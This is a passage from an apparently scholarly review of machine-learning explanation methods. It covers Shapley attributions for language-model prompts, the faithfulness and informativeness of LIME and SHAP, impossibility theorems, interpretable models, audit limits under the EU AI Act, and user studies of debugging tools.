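With a language model, the features can be words, sentences or facts in the prompt. However, the output is not a single number that can be divided among them, and the same prompt can produce different responses. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) tested Shapley values on prompts that listed a hypothetical patient's symptoms and asked OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini for the likely disease. Each symptom was a feature.

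They scored each set of symptoms by comparing the model's answer given that set with its answer to the full prompt, using the similarity between the two answers' embeddings. This measures changes in content only approximately, since two answers with opposite conclusions may use nearly the same words.

The main obstacle is the number of calls to the model. The full calculation looks at every subset of symptoms and asks the model again each time a subset comes up. Saving each subset's answer and reusing it removes the repetition. A sliding window goes further by calculating Shapley values for a few neighbouring symptoms at a time while keeping all the others in the prompt. The cheapest method, leave-one-out, deletes each symptom once. The formulas that Naudot and colleagues give lead to roughly these numbers of calls, with a window of three symptoms:

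| Symptoms | Full calculation | Reused answers | Sliding window | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 64 | 16 | 16 | 5 |
| 10 | 10,240 | 1,024 | 64 | 11 |
| 20 | 20,971,520 | 1,048,576 | 144 | 21 |

If each call took one second, the calculation with reused answers would take about 17 minutes for ten symptoms and 12 days for twenty. Each call would take longer with a reasoning model, which generates lengthy reasoning before its answer.

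Reusing answers also restores local accuracy. If the model gives a different answer each time the same subset comes up, the attributions may not add up to the difference between the outputs for the full prompt and an empty one. But Naudot and colleagues warn that fixing one answer per subset makes the model look more predictable than it is.

The methods that need less computation can mislead in other ways. If the answer depends on two symptoms together, leave-one-out can give each the full credit. If either symptom would have been enough, deleting just one changes nothing, so both get zero. With the sliding window, two symptoms with identical effects can get different scores because of their positions in the prompt.

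In tests with four to ten symptoms, attributions from reused answers matched the full calculation most consistently. Leave-one-out fluctuated noticeably, and the sliding window was between the two. Naudot and colleagues used only one model and meant the experiment mainly as an illustration, so it doesn't show how well the methods that need less computation work on long prompts, where people would need them most.

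*TokenShapley* (2025) avoids the repeated calls in a different way. It aims to show which parts of the supplied text support each token of a response. It stores each passage with the token that followed it, then searches for the passages most similar to the point in the response it is explaining. Shapley values are much easier to compute for this kind of nearest-neighbour search, so the method can calculate them exactly, without sampling. However, they are exact only for the nearest-neighbour model, and the language model may have produced the token for other reasons.

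## How much an explanation reveals about the model

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it matches what the model computes. A method is stable if it gives similar explanations for similar instances, or across repeated runs on one instance. An explanation is plausible if it sounds right to someone who knows the subject. Stability and plausibility are easier to observe than faithfulness, and people can mistake either for it.

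The loan model from the last section approves an application only if the loan is affordable and the applicant has no missed payments. Suppose the lender's software attaches the same sentence to every refusal: "Your repayments are too high for your income." This explanation is stable because it never changes, and most loan officers would find it plausible. But it is false for an applicant with an affordable loan and a missed payment, because the model would still refuse her if her income doubled.

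An analyst with query access could catch this error by doubling the income in the application. An attribution of +1/8 is harder to check, because no single query should return 1/8. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) points out that the usual tests of faithfulness have limited use. Some need the model's true importances, which are rarely available, and others require retraining the model, which an outsider can't do.

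### A test with known importances

Researchers can get the true importance of each feature by explaining a model that people can already read. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) did this in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*. They trained an explainable boosting machine on a US health survey to identify people who had had a heart attack. Its prediction is a sum of learned curves, one for each feature, plus terms for some pairs of features, so researchers can calculate these importances exactly.

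The researchers then treated this model as a black box and compared the KernelSHAP and LIME rankings with the exact ranking. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of feature pairs in the same order in both rankings minus the share in opposite orders.

| Method | Kendall's τ | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP, 25 samples | 0.724 | 86% |
| KernelSHAP, 500 samples | 0.870 | 94% |
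| LIME | about 0.626 | 81% |

LIME did not approach the exact ranking at any sample size. Its top ten features had a Jaccard overlap of 0.45 with the true top ten, where the overlap is the number of features in both lists divided by the number in at least one. LIME therefore got about four of its ten features wrong, since two lists of ten that share six features have an overlap of 6/14, or 0.43. The paper describes the error as roughly half of the ten.

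The comparison probably favours SHAP. For a model that is a sum of single-feature curves, interventional SHAP calculates each curve's contribution exactly, while LIME calculates a different quantity. Suppose a model's score rises by 1 for the 4% of people who have had a stroke and by 0.2 for the 50% who don't exercise. The SHAP values average 0.077 in size for stroke and 0.1 for exercise, because most people haven't had a stroke and get a value near zero for it. LIME compares each person's value with the alternative, so its coefficients have a size of 1 for stroke and 0.2 for exercise for everyone.

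SHAP ranks exercise first and LIME ranks stroke first, and both rankings are correct for what each method measures. A health survey contains many uncommon conditions, so this difference may explain part of LIME's low score.

The test also used only one dataset, and it measured importance across the whole dataset rather than for single predictions. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) compares attributions for single instances with known true values. LIME did well on a linear task, where 91.5% of the features it ranked highest belonged there. On a task where few features mattered, SHAP's rankings had an average correlation of only 0.511 with the true ones. The paper aims to promote a competing method, but its results suggest that LIME's performance depends heavily on the model and the measure used.

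### When methods disagree

Without true importances to check against, practitioners often compare several methods. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods in their work. Of these, 22 almost always applied more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They cared about which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each raised or lowered the prediction. Almost all thought the raw numbers from different methods were not comparable.

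Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into measures. Feature agreement is the share of the top features that two explanations have in common, and rank agreement is the share that also appear in the same position. If one method ranks the top features as income, age, debt and another ranks them as age, income, debt, their feature agreement is 1 and their rank agreement is 1/3.

The researchers compared six methods on four datasets. According to Sarpong and Commey's summary of the results, the median rank correlations were below 0.5. In a survey of 24 other data scientists, 86% of responses came from people who either resolved disagreements with an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or didn't know how to resolve them.

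*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) reports that SHAP and LIME shared eight of their top ten features on a credit-risk model but ranked them differently, with a Kendall's τ of 0.43. The methods agreed on the order of 20 of the 28 pairs these eight features form. With so few features, this much agreement could be due to chance (p = 0.18). LIME's top feature, whether the borrower owned a home, came eleventh under SHAP. If few borrowers owned homes, the cause could be the same as in the stroke example.

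Two explanation methods can disagree without either being wrong. Sarpong and Commey recommend first checking that both methods explain the same output, use the same features and fill in missing values in the same way. Two methods can also agree and still misrepresent the model if they share a flaw, such as running the model on impossible inputs.

Attributions can also differ because the models differ. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) finds that SHAP attributions can disagree between models of different types even when their predictions agree. This disagreement can be correct. In the earlier example of a distance recorded in both kilometres and miles, two models made identical predictions for every real delivery while relying on different columns.

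*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) claims to prove that no feature ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when features are strongly correlated. Suppose two equally accurate models rely on different members of a correlated pair. Faithful rankings would put a different feature first for each model, but stability requires the same order for both. Ranking the two features as tied avoids the conflict but makes the ranking incomplete. This matters to someone who wants an explanation to stay the same after retraining, but it doesn't prevent a faithful explanation of one fixed model.

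People who control a model can also make its explanations misleading on purpose.

### What makes an explanation informative

A faithful explanation can still be uninformative. For example, an applicant learns nothing from "The model refused the loan because its score was below the threshold." Günther and colleagues therefore ask whether an explanation narrows down what the model could be.

This definition of an informative explanation starts with the set of models that the recipient considers possible. The prediction rules out every model that would have given a different output for this instance, and the explanation may then rule out more. The explanation is informative if the remaining models are less complex as a set than those left by the prediction alone. Ruling out a few models is not enough if the remaining set is just as flexible.

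Their measure is Rademacher complexity, the ability of a set of models to fit random labels. It is calculated by drawing n instances at random, giving each a label of +1 or −1 by coin flip, and finding the model in the set that best matches the labels:

R = average over draws of [ max over f of (1/n) Σ σᵢ f(xᵢ) ]

Here σᵢ is the random label of instance xᵢ. If outputs lie between −1 and 1, a set that can fit any labels scores 1 and a set containing a single model scores 0.

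The loan example is small enough to calculate by hand. Two yes-or-no conditions make four equally common types of applicant, so there are 16 possible models. Suppose the applicant has an affordable loan and a missed payment, and count an approval as +1 and a refusal as −1. With one random instance (n = 1), the results are:

| What the applicant learns | Models still possible | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
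| Nothing | 16 | 1 |
| The refusal | 8 | 3/4 |
| The refusal, and that the score was too low | 8 | 3/4 |
| The refusal, and that a clean record would have led to approval | 4 | 1/2 |
| The refusal, and that the model refuses everyone with a missed payment | 4 | 1/2 |
| The refusal and both SHAP values | 1 | 0 |

An applicant who knows that the four types are equally common can work out the entire model from the SHAP values. For a model this simple, every real explanation in the table is informative.

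Most of this information disappears when features are continuous and models are very flexible. Suppose a lender tells an applicant that it would have approved her with an income of $2,334. A sufficiently flexible model could approve her application at that income and refuse it at $2,335. If incomes vary continuously, a randomly drawn applicant almost never has an income of exactly $2,334. The models consistent with the counterfactual can therefore fit random labels as well as before, so the counterfactual is not informative.

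The argument is less obvious for SHAP, which uses the model's outputs across the whole dataset. But the SHAP values for one instance depend only on the model's average output and its outputs for inputs that share at least one feature value with that instance. A randomly drawn instance almost never shares an exact value of a continuous feature with it, so a deep enough decision tree can fit any labels on randomly drawn instances while keeping the required SHAP values.

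Günther and colleagues prove the following results, among others:

| Explanation | Not informative if the model could be | Informative if the model must be |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any differentiable function | A function whose gradient is limited and changes slowly |
| Interventional SHAP | A decision tree of any depth | A tree of limited depth |
| Anchor with exceptions | A tree of any depth | A tree of limited depth |
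| Anchor without exceptions | – | A tree of any depth |
| Counterfactual that may not be the closest | A tree of any depth, or any continuous function | A tree of limited depth |
| Closest possible counterfactual | – | A tree of any depth, or any continuous function |

Anchors without exceptions and closest counterfactuals are informative even for very flexible models because they describe a whole region. If the approved application nearest to a rejected one is a known distance away, the model must reject every application closer than that. Practical counterfactual methods usually find a nearby approval without guaranteeing that it is the nearest, so they don't show that the model rejects everything closer.

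A developer can make other explanations informative by disclosing more about the model, such as a limit on how quickly its output changes, or by guaranteeing that the explanation changes only slowly within a stated distance of the instance. Günther and colleagues prove that such a guarantee makes gradients informative if the model's slope is also limited.

They prove that SHAP is uninformative even for sums of single-feature curves, if each curve can be a tree of any depth. For such a model, SHAP gives the exact contribution of each of the applicant's values, but not what any other value would contribute. A correct explanation of one application may therefore be no help in predicting the next.

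Günther and colleagues conclude that current local explanations are "meaningless" unless the developer vouches for the model's simplicity or the explanation's stability. This seems too strong. An applicant who learns that the model would approve her at $2,334 has learned something useful, even if it reveals nothing about other applicants. The definition of an informative explanation also doesn't allow for degrees. A tree limited to a depth of 1,000 counts as simple enough for SHAP to be informative, even though SHAP might provide very little information. Günther and colleagues acknowledge that the next step is to measure how much information an explanation provides.

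### The impossibility theorems

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) ask whether someone who sees only an attribution can work out how the model responds to changes in a feature near the instance, such as whether a higher income would raise or lower a particular applicant's score.

Their main theorem covers attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete, or locally accurate, if the baseline and the attributions add up to the prediction. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients between a baseline input and the instance.

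Suppose a model uses only income, rescaled to run evenly from −1 to 1, and an applicant has an income of 0. Consider three possible models:

- The score equals income.
- The score equals minus income.
- The score is always 0.

All three models give this applicant a score of 0 and have an average score of 0, so her SHAP value for income is 0 under each. But a raise would help her under one model, hurt her under another and make no difference under the third.

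The theorem generalises this example. For any two ways a flexible model might behave near an instance, there are models that behave in each way and have the same attribution. If a rule uses only the attribution to tell the two behaviours apart, its success rates on the hardest model of each kind add up to at most 100%, which a coin flip also achieves.

This is a worst case, and trained models might be easier to tell apart, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets. They took 20 test instances per dataset and changed features by up to 10% of their range. They checked whether attributions could predict the direction of the change in output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment.

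Gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did well on images. The version of LIME in these experiments sampled altered inputs close to the instance. The standard LIME software for tabular data samples much farther from the instance, so the result may not apply to it.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend querying the model directly. To find out whether a small change in a feature affects the output, an analyst can try many small changes. An ICE curve does this for one feature. The number of queries needed grows quickly when several features may change together. In one example with ten features, they estimate that about 20,000 queries would detect a sensitive model more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms, if there is a known limit on how fast the output can change.

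*The Query Channel* (2026) adds a different limit. Even if a simple and valid explanation exists, the randomly masked inputs that LIME and KernelSHAP use may not provide enough information to recover it.

Both sets of theorems rely on the fact that a flexible model can vary wherever the explanation doesn't constrain it. Günther and colleagues consider what an explanation reveals about the rest of the model, and their analysis includes anchors and counterfactuals. Bilodeau and colleagues consider specific questions about the model's behaviour near the instance, and their main theorem applies only to attributions.

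Neither result applies to errors measured on data. If a model gets 600 of 2,000 new rainy-night deliveries wrong, its error rate on such deliveries is about 30%, give or take two percentage points. This is true however complex the model is, as long as the 2,000 are a random sample of the deliveries that matter. Manifold's scatterplots and the slice searches are based on measured errors like these, so the theorems weaken neither of them, though they do weaken any explanation of an error's cause that rests only on an attribution.

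### Rudin's case for interpretable models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that developers should avoid the problem altogether. The title of her paper was *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*. Its central argument can be set out in four steps:

1. An explanation that matched a black-box model everywhere would be equivalent to the model, so a simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere.
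2. If people can't tell where the explanation is wrong, they can't know when to trust it.
3. When the data has meaningful features, an interpretable model can usually be about as accurate as a black box.
4. Developers should therefore use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions.

An explanation that stands in for the whole model must be wrong somewhere if it is simpler than the model, but a partial statement can be simpler and still be true. For example, "The model refuses everyone with a missed payment" leaves out half of the loan model's rule but has no exceptions.

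The concern about trust is harder to answer. In the known-importance test, someone without access to the exact importances could not have known which of LIME's top ten features were wrong. Leonelli (2026) adds in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* that a person who challenges a LIME or SHAP explanation is challenging an approximation rather than the decision itself.

The claim about accuracy has good support on tabular data. Bin Tareaf and colleagues compared the explainable boosting machine, an interpretable model, with nine other models after removing two features that mostly recorded existing heart disease. They used AUROC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen person who has had a heart attack a higher score than one who hasn't. The explainable boosting machine scored 0.8430, and the best of the others scored 0.8440. The interpretable model also took 0.1 seconds to score 88,413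 people, while the most accurate model took over 19 minutes.

This dataset may be an easy case for interpretable models, since even logistic regression scored 0.8405. An explainable boosting machine with 37 curves and many pairwise terms is also much harder to read than a short rule list. An analyst can inspect each part exactly but may not be able to keep the whole model in mind.

Images and free text pose a more serious difficulty, because short rules about pixels or words rarely predict well. Leonelli observes that Rudin wrote when developers could still choose between an interpretable model and a black box. He argues that this choice no longer exists in many applications of language models, because a decision tree can't do the same tasks.

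Rudin's advice is also for people who choose or build models. A hospital that has already bought a system, or a regulator investigating one, has to examine the existing model. The hospital might follow her advice the next time it buys a system, but it still needs to know where the current one fails.

An explanation also doesn't need to be as reliable for finding faults as for justifying decisions. An engineer may waste an afternoon testing a false explanation, but the test can show that it is false. With the newsgroup classifier, for example, LIME only had to suggest that the message headers were the problem, because counts from the training data could confirm it. An applicant who gets a false explanation in a refusal letter usually can't test it, and may spend months fixing the wrong problem. Rudin's argument is therefore much stronger against using these methods to justify decisions than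 against using them to look for faults.

### Language models built to be interpretable

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) try to extend the interpretable approach to text in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. Guide Labs, the company where they work, trained Steerling-8B, a language model with about eight billion parameters and a layer of named concepts between its main network and its output. The score of each possible token is an exact sum of contributions from these concepts and from an unnamed remainder.

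No existing list of concepts was large enough, so the company built one. Its software extracted hundreds of millions of tags from documents, merged them into more than 33,000 concepts, and used those to label over a trillion tokens of text. Because the model uses the concepts to produce its output, a user can change what the model writes by strengthening or suppressing a concept, without any retraining.

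The company's measurements put Steerling-8B within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similarly sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computation in training. In experiments covering a thousandfold range of computation, the concept layer reduced performance slightly, and the reduction did not grow with the size of the training run. Outside researchers would need to confirm both claims, and eight billion parameters is small for a language model today.

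The exact sum covers only the last step. If "medical advice" contributed strongly to a word, the model did use that concept, but the part that activated it is still a large neural network. The label could also be a poor description of what the concept responds to. Steerling-8B makes one part of its computation readable, which KernelSHAP can't do, but the model as a whole can't be read like a short rule list.

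Leonelli proposes using a language model only to extract facts from documents, such as an applicant's income and employment status. A Bayesian network, a diagram of variables and the probabilities that connect them, would then make the decision. Experts would specify the network in advance, so an applicant could dispute a particular step. The language model could still make errors when it turns text into facts, and Leonelli treats that translation as an unsolved problem. His paper argues for this design but does not test a working system.

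### What an audit can't learn from outputs

Someone auditing a finished model may only be able to query it, but that is enough to answer some important questions. Bin Tareaf and colleagues found that, at one screening threshold, their interpretable model detected 89.0% of the men who had had heart attacks but only 75.4% of the women. Finding this gap required only predictions and recorded outcomes. A boosted-tree model had almost the same gap.

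An auditor can't determine from a model's outputs alone how it behaves on inputs that nobody has tried. If she sends 3,000 random requests and sees no failure, she can be 95% confident that the failure rate on requests of that kind is below 0.1%. But if the model misbehaves only when a request contains one particular eight-digit number, and each test request contains a different random eight-digit number, her chance of finding the right one is 0.003%.

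A model's outputs also do not always show why an answer is correct. The model may solve a problem with a general method or recognise the problem from its training data. Testing it on new problems can help tell these apart, but only if the two methods would give different answers.

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper, Ezell and colleagues argue that auditors should be able to examine a model's weights and internal activity, and to fine-tune it. With gradients, an auditor can search for harmful inputs instead of guessing them. They also want auditors to have information from outside the model, such as documentation and training data, the kind needed to explain the misleading glucose curve.

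Access to a model's internals makes more tests possible, but the auditor still has to confirm that a suspected mechanism affects the output. Madsen and colleagues point out that a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's internal activity, can show that information is present without showing that the model uses it.

Auditors who receive only decisions and explanations are in a weaker position than those who can send queries. Günther and colleagues cite work from 2024 showing that local explanations are hard to check afterwards. An auditor can expose a false rule by finding an applicant who meets it but got a different decision. If the rule applies to one applicant in 10,000, she would need about 10,000 records to expect to find one applicant who meets it.

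### Article 86 of the EU AI Act

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that an organisation bases on the output of a high-risk AI system. It covers most of the uses listed in Annex III, which include assessing creditworthiness and selecting job applicants, but not critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it, and EU or national law can make exceptions.

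Article 86 requires the organisation that used the system to provide "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. It doesn't mention SHAP, counterfactuals or any other method. A lender can describe the system's role without any of them, for instance by saying whether an employee reviewed the score and could overrule it.

The main elements of the decision are harder to explain if the lender relied on a complex model. Günther and colleagues find it hard to imagine that current local explanations would be suitable under the Act without additional information. This is their reading, not a court's, and the Act doesn't require an explanation that would let someone reconstruct the model. But a false reason could hardly count as meaningful, so a lender would be wise to check LIME or SHAP results with direct queries before sending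 them to applicants.

Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. Amendments that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the duties for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026). Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, so its date may not have changed. But the right it grants applies only to systems classed as high-risk, and the classification rules appear to have been postponed too. An applicant therefore may not be able to rely on that right before December 2027.

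## Whether these tools help people find and fix faults

People using a tool that shows accurate information about a model may still misread the display, overlook the fault or settle on the wrong cause. Researchers therefore have to study people using a tool to find out whether it helps. The 2018 Manifold paper reports such a study, based on interviews.

### What Manifold's first users said

Zhang and colleagues interviewed ten practitioners at Uber: two AI researchers who worked on text, three data scientists, and five engineers from the company's machine learning platform. All ten had been involved in the project and had used the tool on Uber's models.

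They said debugging usually starts with the instances a model gets most wrong. Comparing even four or five models with ordinary scores was tedious, because they had to write complicated filters to isolate a group of instances and had little guidance on where to set the thresholds. They all agreed that plotting two models together helped them find suspicious instances faster. One data scientist described the models as "different lenses to examine data". They also liked moving from models to features, because findings about features gave them something to change.

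Two data scientists were confused at first by the negative half of each of the plot's axes, where points seemed to have a negative probability. The designers tried a version in which every quadrant starts from zero in its lower left corner. Several users then found it harder to select points across two quadrants, so Manifold offers this version only as an option. Once the two data scientists were used to the original plot, they found it better than the alternatives for selecting points.

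Interviews are a good way to discover design problems like this one, but they are weak evidence that a tool works. People who worked on a project may be inclined to like the result. The interviews had no comparison group, and nobody counted the faults that users found or measured the time they saved. The paper's case studies don't provide the missing evidence, because the horror-author study ends before any repair and stacking alone could explain the better bike-rental score.

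### What a stronger test needs

In a stronger test, researchers plant a fault without telling participants what it is. For example, they could record one district's distances in a delivery dataset in miles instead of kilometres, then mark each participant's diagnosis as right or wrong. Some participants should get a model without the planted fault, because otherwise a tool that leads people to report the fault in every model would appear to work well.

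The test also needs comparison groups. One group could use Manifold, another a sortable table of the same stored predictions, and a third only summary scores. The table group is needed to tell whether any benefit came from Manifold's charts or simply from seeing individual predictions.

Such a test takes many more than ten people. If 40% of participants would find the fault with the table and 60% with Manifold, the researchers would need about 97 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level.

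Finally, the researchers have to choose what to measure. Studies often merge three outcomes:

- **Understanding:** the user can predict what the model will do or say what it relies on.
- **Appropriate trust:** the user accepts the model's correct predictions and rejects its mistakes.
- **Repair:** the user changes the model or its data, and the new model does better on fresh data.

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), 54 people used each model's labels and attributions to assess classifiers of dog photographs in five conditions that the researchers had set up in advance. Researchers using this design need to check whether participants relied on the attributions or just noticed wrong labels. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) proposed a shared collection of faulty models and datasets with planted misleading clues, and warned that results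 from existing evaluations might not carry over to real use.

### Data scientists and faulty data

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) tested whether data scientists could find known faults. They asked six data scientists about common problems in their work, then built those problems into census data and a set of tasks. The model predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year.

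Eleven people with machine learning experience explored the data and a trained model. Six used charts of a generalised additive model (GAM), which adds up a separate curve for each feature. The other five used SHAP charts of a boosted-tree model.

| Problem | Participants who noticed it, out of 11 |
|---|---|
| 10% of high earners had their age replaced by the average, 38 | 4 |
| One type of employer appeared under three names | 1 |
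| Two columns recorded the same information about education | 3 |
| Weekly working hours were in arbitrary ranges | 3 |
| The model was based on 1994 data and might not suit the present | 10 |
| Twenty misclassified people were too few to show how to improve the model | 8 |

The paper reports that participants noticed an average of 2.5 of the six problems, but even this overstates how much the charts helped, because people could recognise the last two problems from general knowledge. Participants noticed the first four, which were in the data, 11 times out of a possible 44, even though the questions named the affected features and the researchers gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion.

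The false ages resemble the filled-in glucose readings that a partial dependence curve had exposed. Here too the predictions spiked at the filled-in value, but seven of the eleven participants didn't question it. One wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it", and added that it made sense. On average, participants rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

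Every participant used one of the tools, so the study can't show whether the charts were better or worse than looking at the data directly. It does show that people can see a clear sign of a fault and explain it away.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience. About half saw normal charts, while the rest saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. The rearranged charts reduced people's confidence in the model. But they made no significant difference to how reasonable people found the explanations, how many voiced suspicions, or how ready they thought the model was for deployment. Across all groups, about two-thirds rated the model as more ready than not.

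GAM users read their charts more accurately than SHAP users did and found the task less demanding. The two tools explained different models, so the charts may not account for all of the difference, although both models were about 90% accurate. Only 5.6% of people in the survey accurately described the score axis on the charts for single predictions, and only 1.9% did so on the charts for the whole dataset.

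### An apartment with three bathrooms

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments, with 3,800 members of the public, that tested whether people catch more of a model's mistakes when they can see how it works. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model. Some saw the model's coefficients, and others saw only its predictions. In the first three experiments, the model used either two or eight features.

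The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it priced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms far too high. The researchers measured how much participants' own estimates differed from the model's price.

| Experiment | Participants | Set-up | Did people who saw the coefficients correct the price less? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Yes |
| 2 | 750 | Prices divided by ten | Yes |
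| 3 | 1,000 | Participants made their own estimates before seeing the model | No significant difference |
| 4 | 800, half in each set-up | No warning | Yes |
| | | Warning about the unusual apartment | No significant difference |

In the first two experiments, people who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model were the best at predicting its output. However, on ordinary apartments they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw only the predictions of the eight-feature model. On the three-bathroom apartment, people who saw coefficients were worse at noticing the model's mistake than those who didn't.

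Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the extra numbers distracted people from the apartment itself. The warning supports this, because it directed people to the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. But while the researchers knew which apartments were unusual, a company would need a way to detect them. Asking people for their own estimate first would be simpler, but Experiment 3 differed from the first two in other ways too, so it doesn't prove that the early estimate made the difference.

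These results come from members of the public using a linear model, so they are weak evidence about engineers using Manifold or SHAP. They are more relevant to Rudin's case for interpretable models, because they show that a readable model doesn't automatically help people catch its mistakes. Yet the researchers point out that the visible coefficients helped them, as experts looking for a weakness, design the apartments that the model would misprice.

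### From a slice to a correct hypothesis

When a slice-discovery method returns a group of images, somebody has to work out what the images have in common. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested whether people could do this correctly. They used errors that an image model had made naturally, so the researchers couldn't know in advance which hypotheses were right.

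Fifteen computer science students each looked at 12 groups of 20 images and described where they thought the model did badly, for example on "broccoli on pizza". The groups came from Domino, from a similar method called PlaneSpot, or from a random sample of the model's errors. The researchers then found up to 40 images that matched each description. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on those images was more than 20 percentage points lower than its accuracy for that type of object.

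| Source of the images | Correct hypotheses | Average number of images that fitted the description, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. That difference is good evidence that such a tool can help people find where a model fails. The 35% shows how much people can learn just by looking at errors.

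People's descriptions fitted PlaneSpot's groups as well as they fitted Domino's, but people formed fewer correct hypotheses from PlaneSpot's. Across both methods, a group's coherence did not indicate that the hypothesis was correct. When at least 15 of the 20 images fitted the description, 60% of the hypotheses were correct, compared with 61% of all hypotheses.

This happens because the methods look for errors. Suppose a dataset has 200 photographs of giraffes behind trees, and the model misses 40 of them, or 20%, which is also its miss rate for all giraffes. A method could put 20 of those misses in one group. "Giraffes behind trees" would describe every image in the group, but the model would be no worse at detecting giraffes behind trees than giraffes in general.

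People also disagreed about what they saw. Three students described each group. For the two discovery methods, all three gave equivalent descriptions only 25% of the time. For 30% of the groups, all three descriptions were different.

The percentages are less certain than they look. Johnson and colleagues left out 44 of the 180 hypotheses because they couldn't find at least 15 matching images for each one. Their standard errors also match a calculation that treats every hypothesis as independent, although each method contributed only 20 groups and each student wrote 12 hypotheses. Domino's advantage over random errors is probably large enough to remain under a stricter analysis, but the study covers only one model and five types of object.

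### Clues that nobody is looking for

The message headers in the newsgroup data were spuriously correlated with the answer, meaning that they predicted it in the training data but had no real connection with it. People could spot the headers in LIME's explanation because they were obviously irrelevant.

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied what happens when the user doesn't know what clue to look for. They added artificial clues to datasets and trained models that verifiably relied on them. They then tested attributions, rankings of training examples, and concept activation, which measures a model's response to a concept a person has chosen.

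All three kinds of explanation were ineffective when the spurious clue was unknown, especially when it was something hard to see, such as a blurred background. Attributions also produced false alarms, suggesting that a model relied on a spurious clue when it didn't. An engineer who acted on such an alarm could remove a harmless feature and leave the real fault in place.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic. According to its subtitle, some explanations "may be effective" for the same purpose, and it proposes a way to score how well any type of explanation serves it. Even if a method scores well, researchers would still need to test whether people notice the clue when they read the explanations.

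### When a language model writes the diagnosis

Some newer tools use a language model to describe errors. In VibE, GPT-4 summarises a group of images and suggests possible causes. VISLIX writes an explanation for each mistaken detection and then combines them into one for the whole slice. Yan and colleagues provide written explanations partly because people's own accounts of a slice can be inconsistent or biased, and they cite findings by Johnson and colleagues on this point.

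A generated description may be more consistent without being more accurate. A language model that sees only a selected group of errors could also describe them as "giraffes behind trees". Both tools let users test an idea by searching for more images that match it. This addresses the problem if people do it, but the engineers Yuan and colleagues interviewed rarely did.

Yuan and colleagues evaluated VibE through three case studies with expert interviews. They concluded that the generated summaries helped with error analysis, although the language model's output could be ambiguous or uncertain. This evidence has many of the same limits as the interviews about Manifold, because an expert can find a summary useful even when it is wrong.

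Yan and colleagues evaluated VISLIX with an expert study and three use cases, and used its findings to fine-tune a model. Researchers could measure what the slices contribute to such a repair by fine-tuning a second copy of the model on the same number of randomly chosen images and comparing the two models on new data.

The experiments by Kempf and colleagues with planted behaviours come closer to properly testing written diagnoses. They measured whether the diagnosis was correct, but not whether it would help an engineer.

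### Understanding, trust and repair

The evidence that these tools help people understand models is strongest for simple displays, such as the histograms in Squares, and for simple models, such as the two-feature model of apartment prices. Of the tools tested here, Domino has the clearest support for finding where a model fails.

There is less evidence that these tools help people trust a model to the right degree. Rearranged charts made people in the survey less confident in the model, but not significantly less willing to deploy it. In the apartment experiments, the warning helped people correct the model's mistakes, but it drew attention to the unusual case and didn't explain the model.

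The evidence is weakest on whether these tools help people repair models, because no one changed a model in the experiments by Kaur, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and Johnson and their colleagues. The controlled experiment with FeatureInsight came closer to testing this, because thinking of useful features is a step towards a repair. *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (2020) cites a 2015 study by Kulesza and colleagues as evidence that people can debug a model better when their expectations match its behaviour.

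### Training, artificial tasks and the wrong tool

One defence of these tools is that participants had too little training. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged that new users could take a long time to learn Manifold's plot, and said that training was necessary. The survey by Kaur and colleagues partly supports this defence, since people who had used machine learning for longer read the charts more accurately and gave the model lower ratings for deployment.

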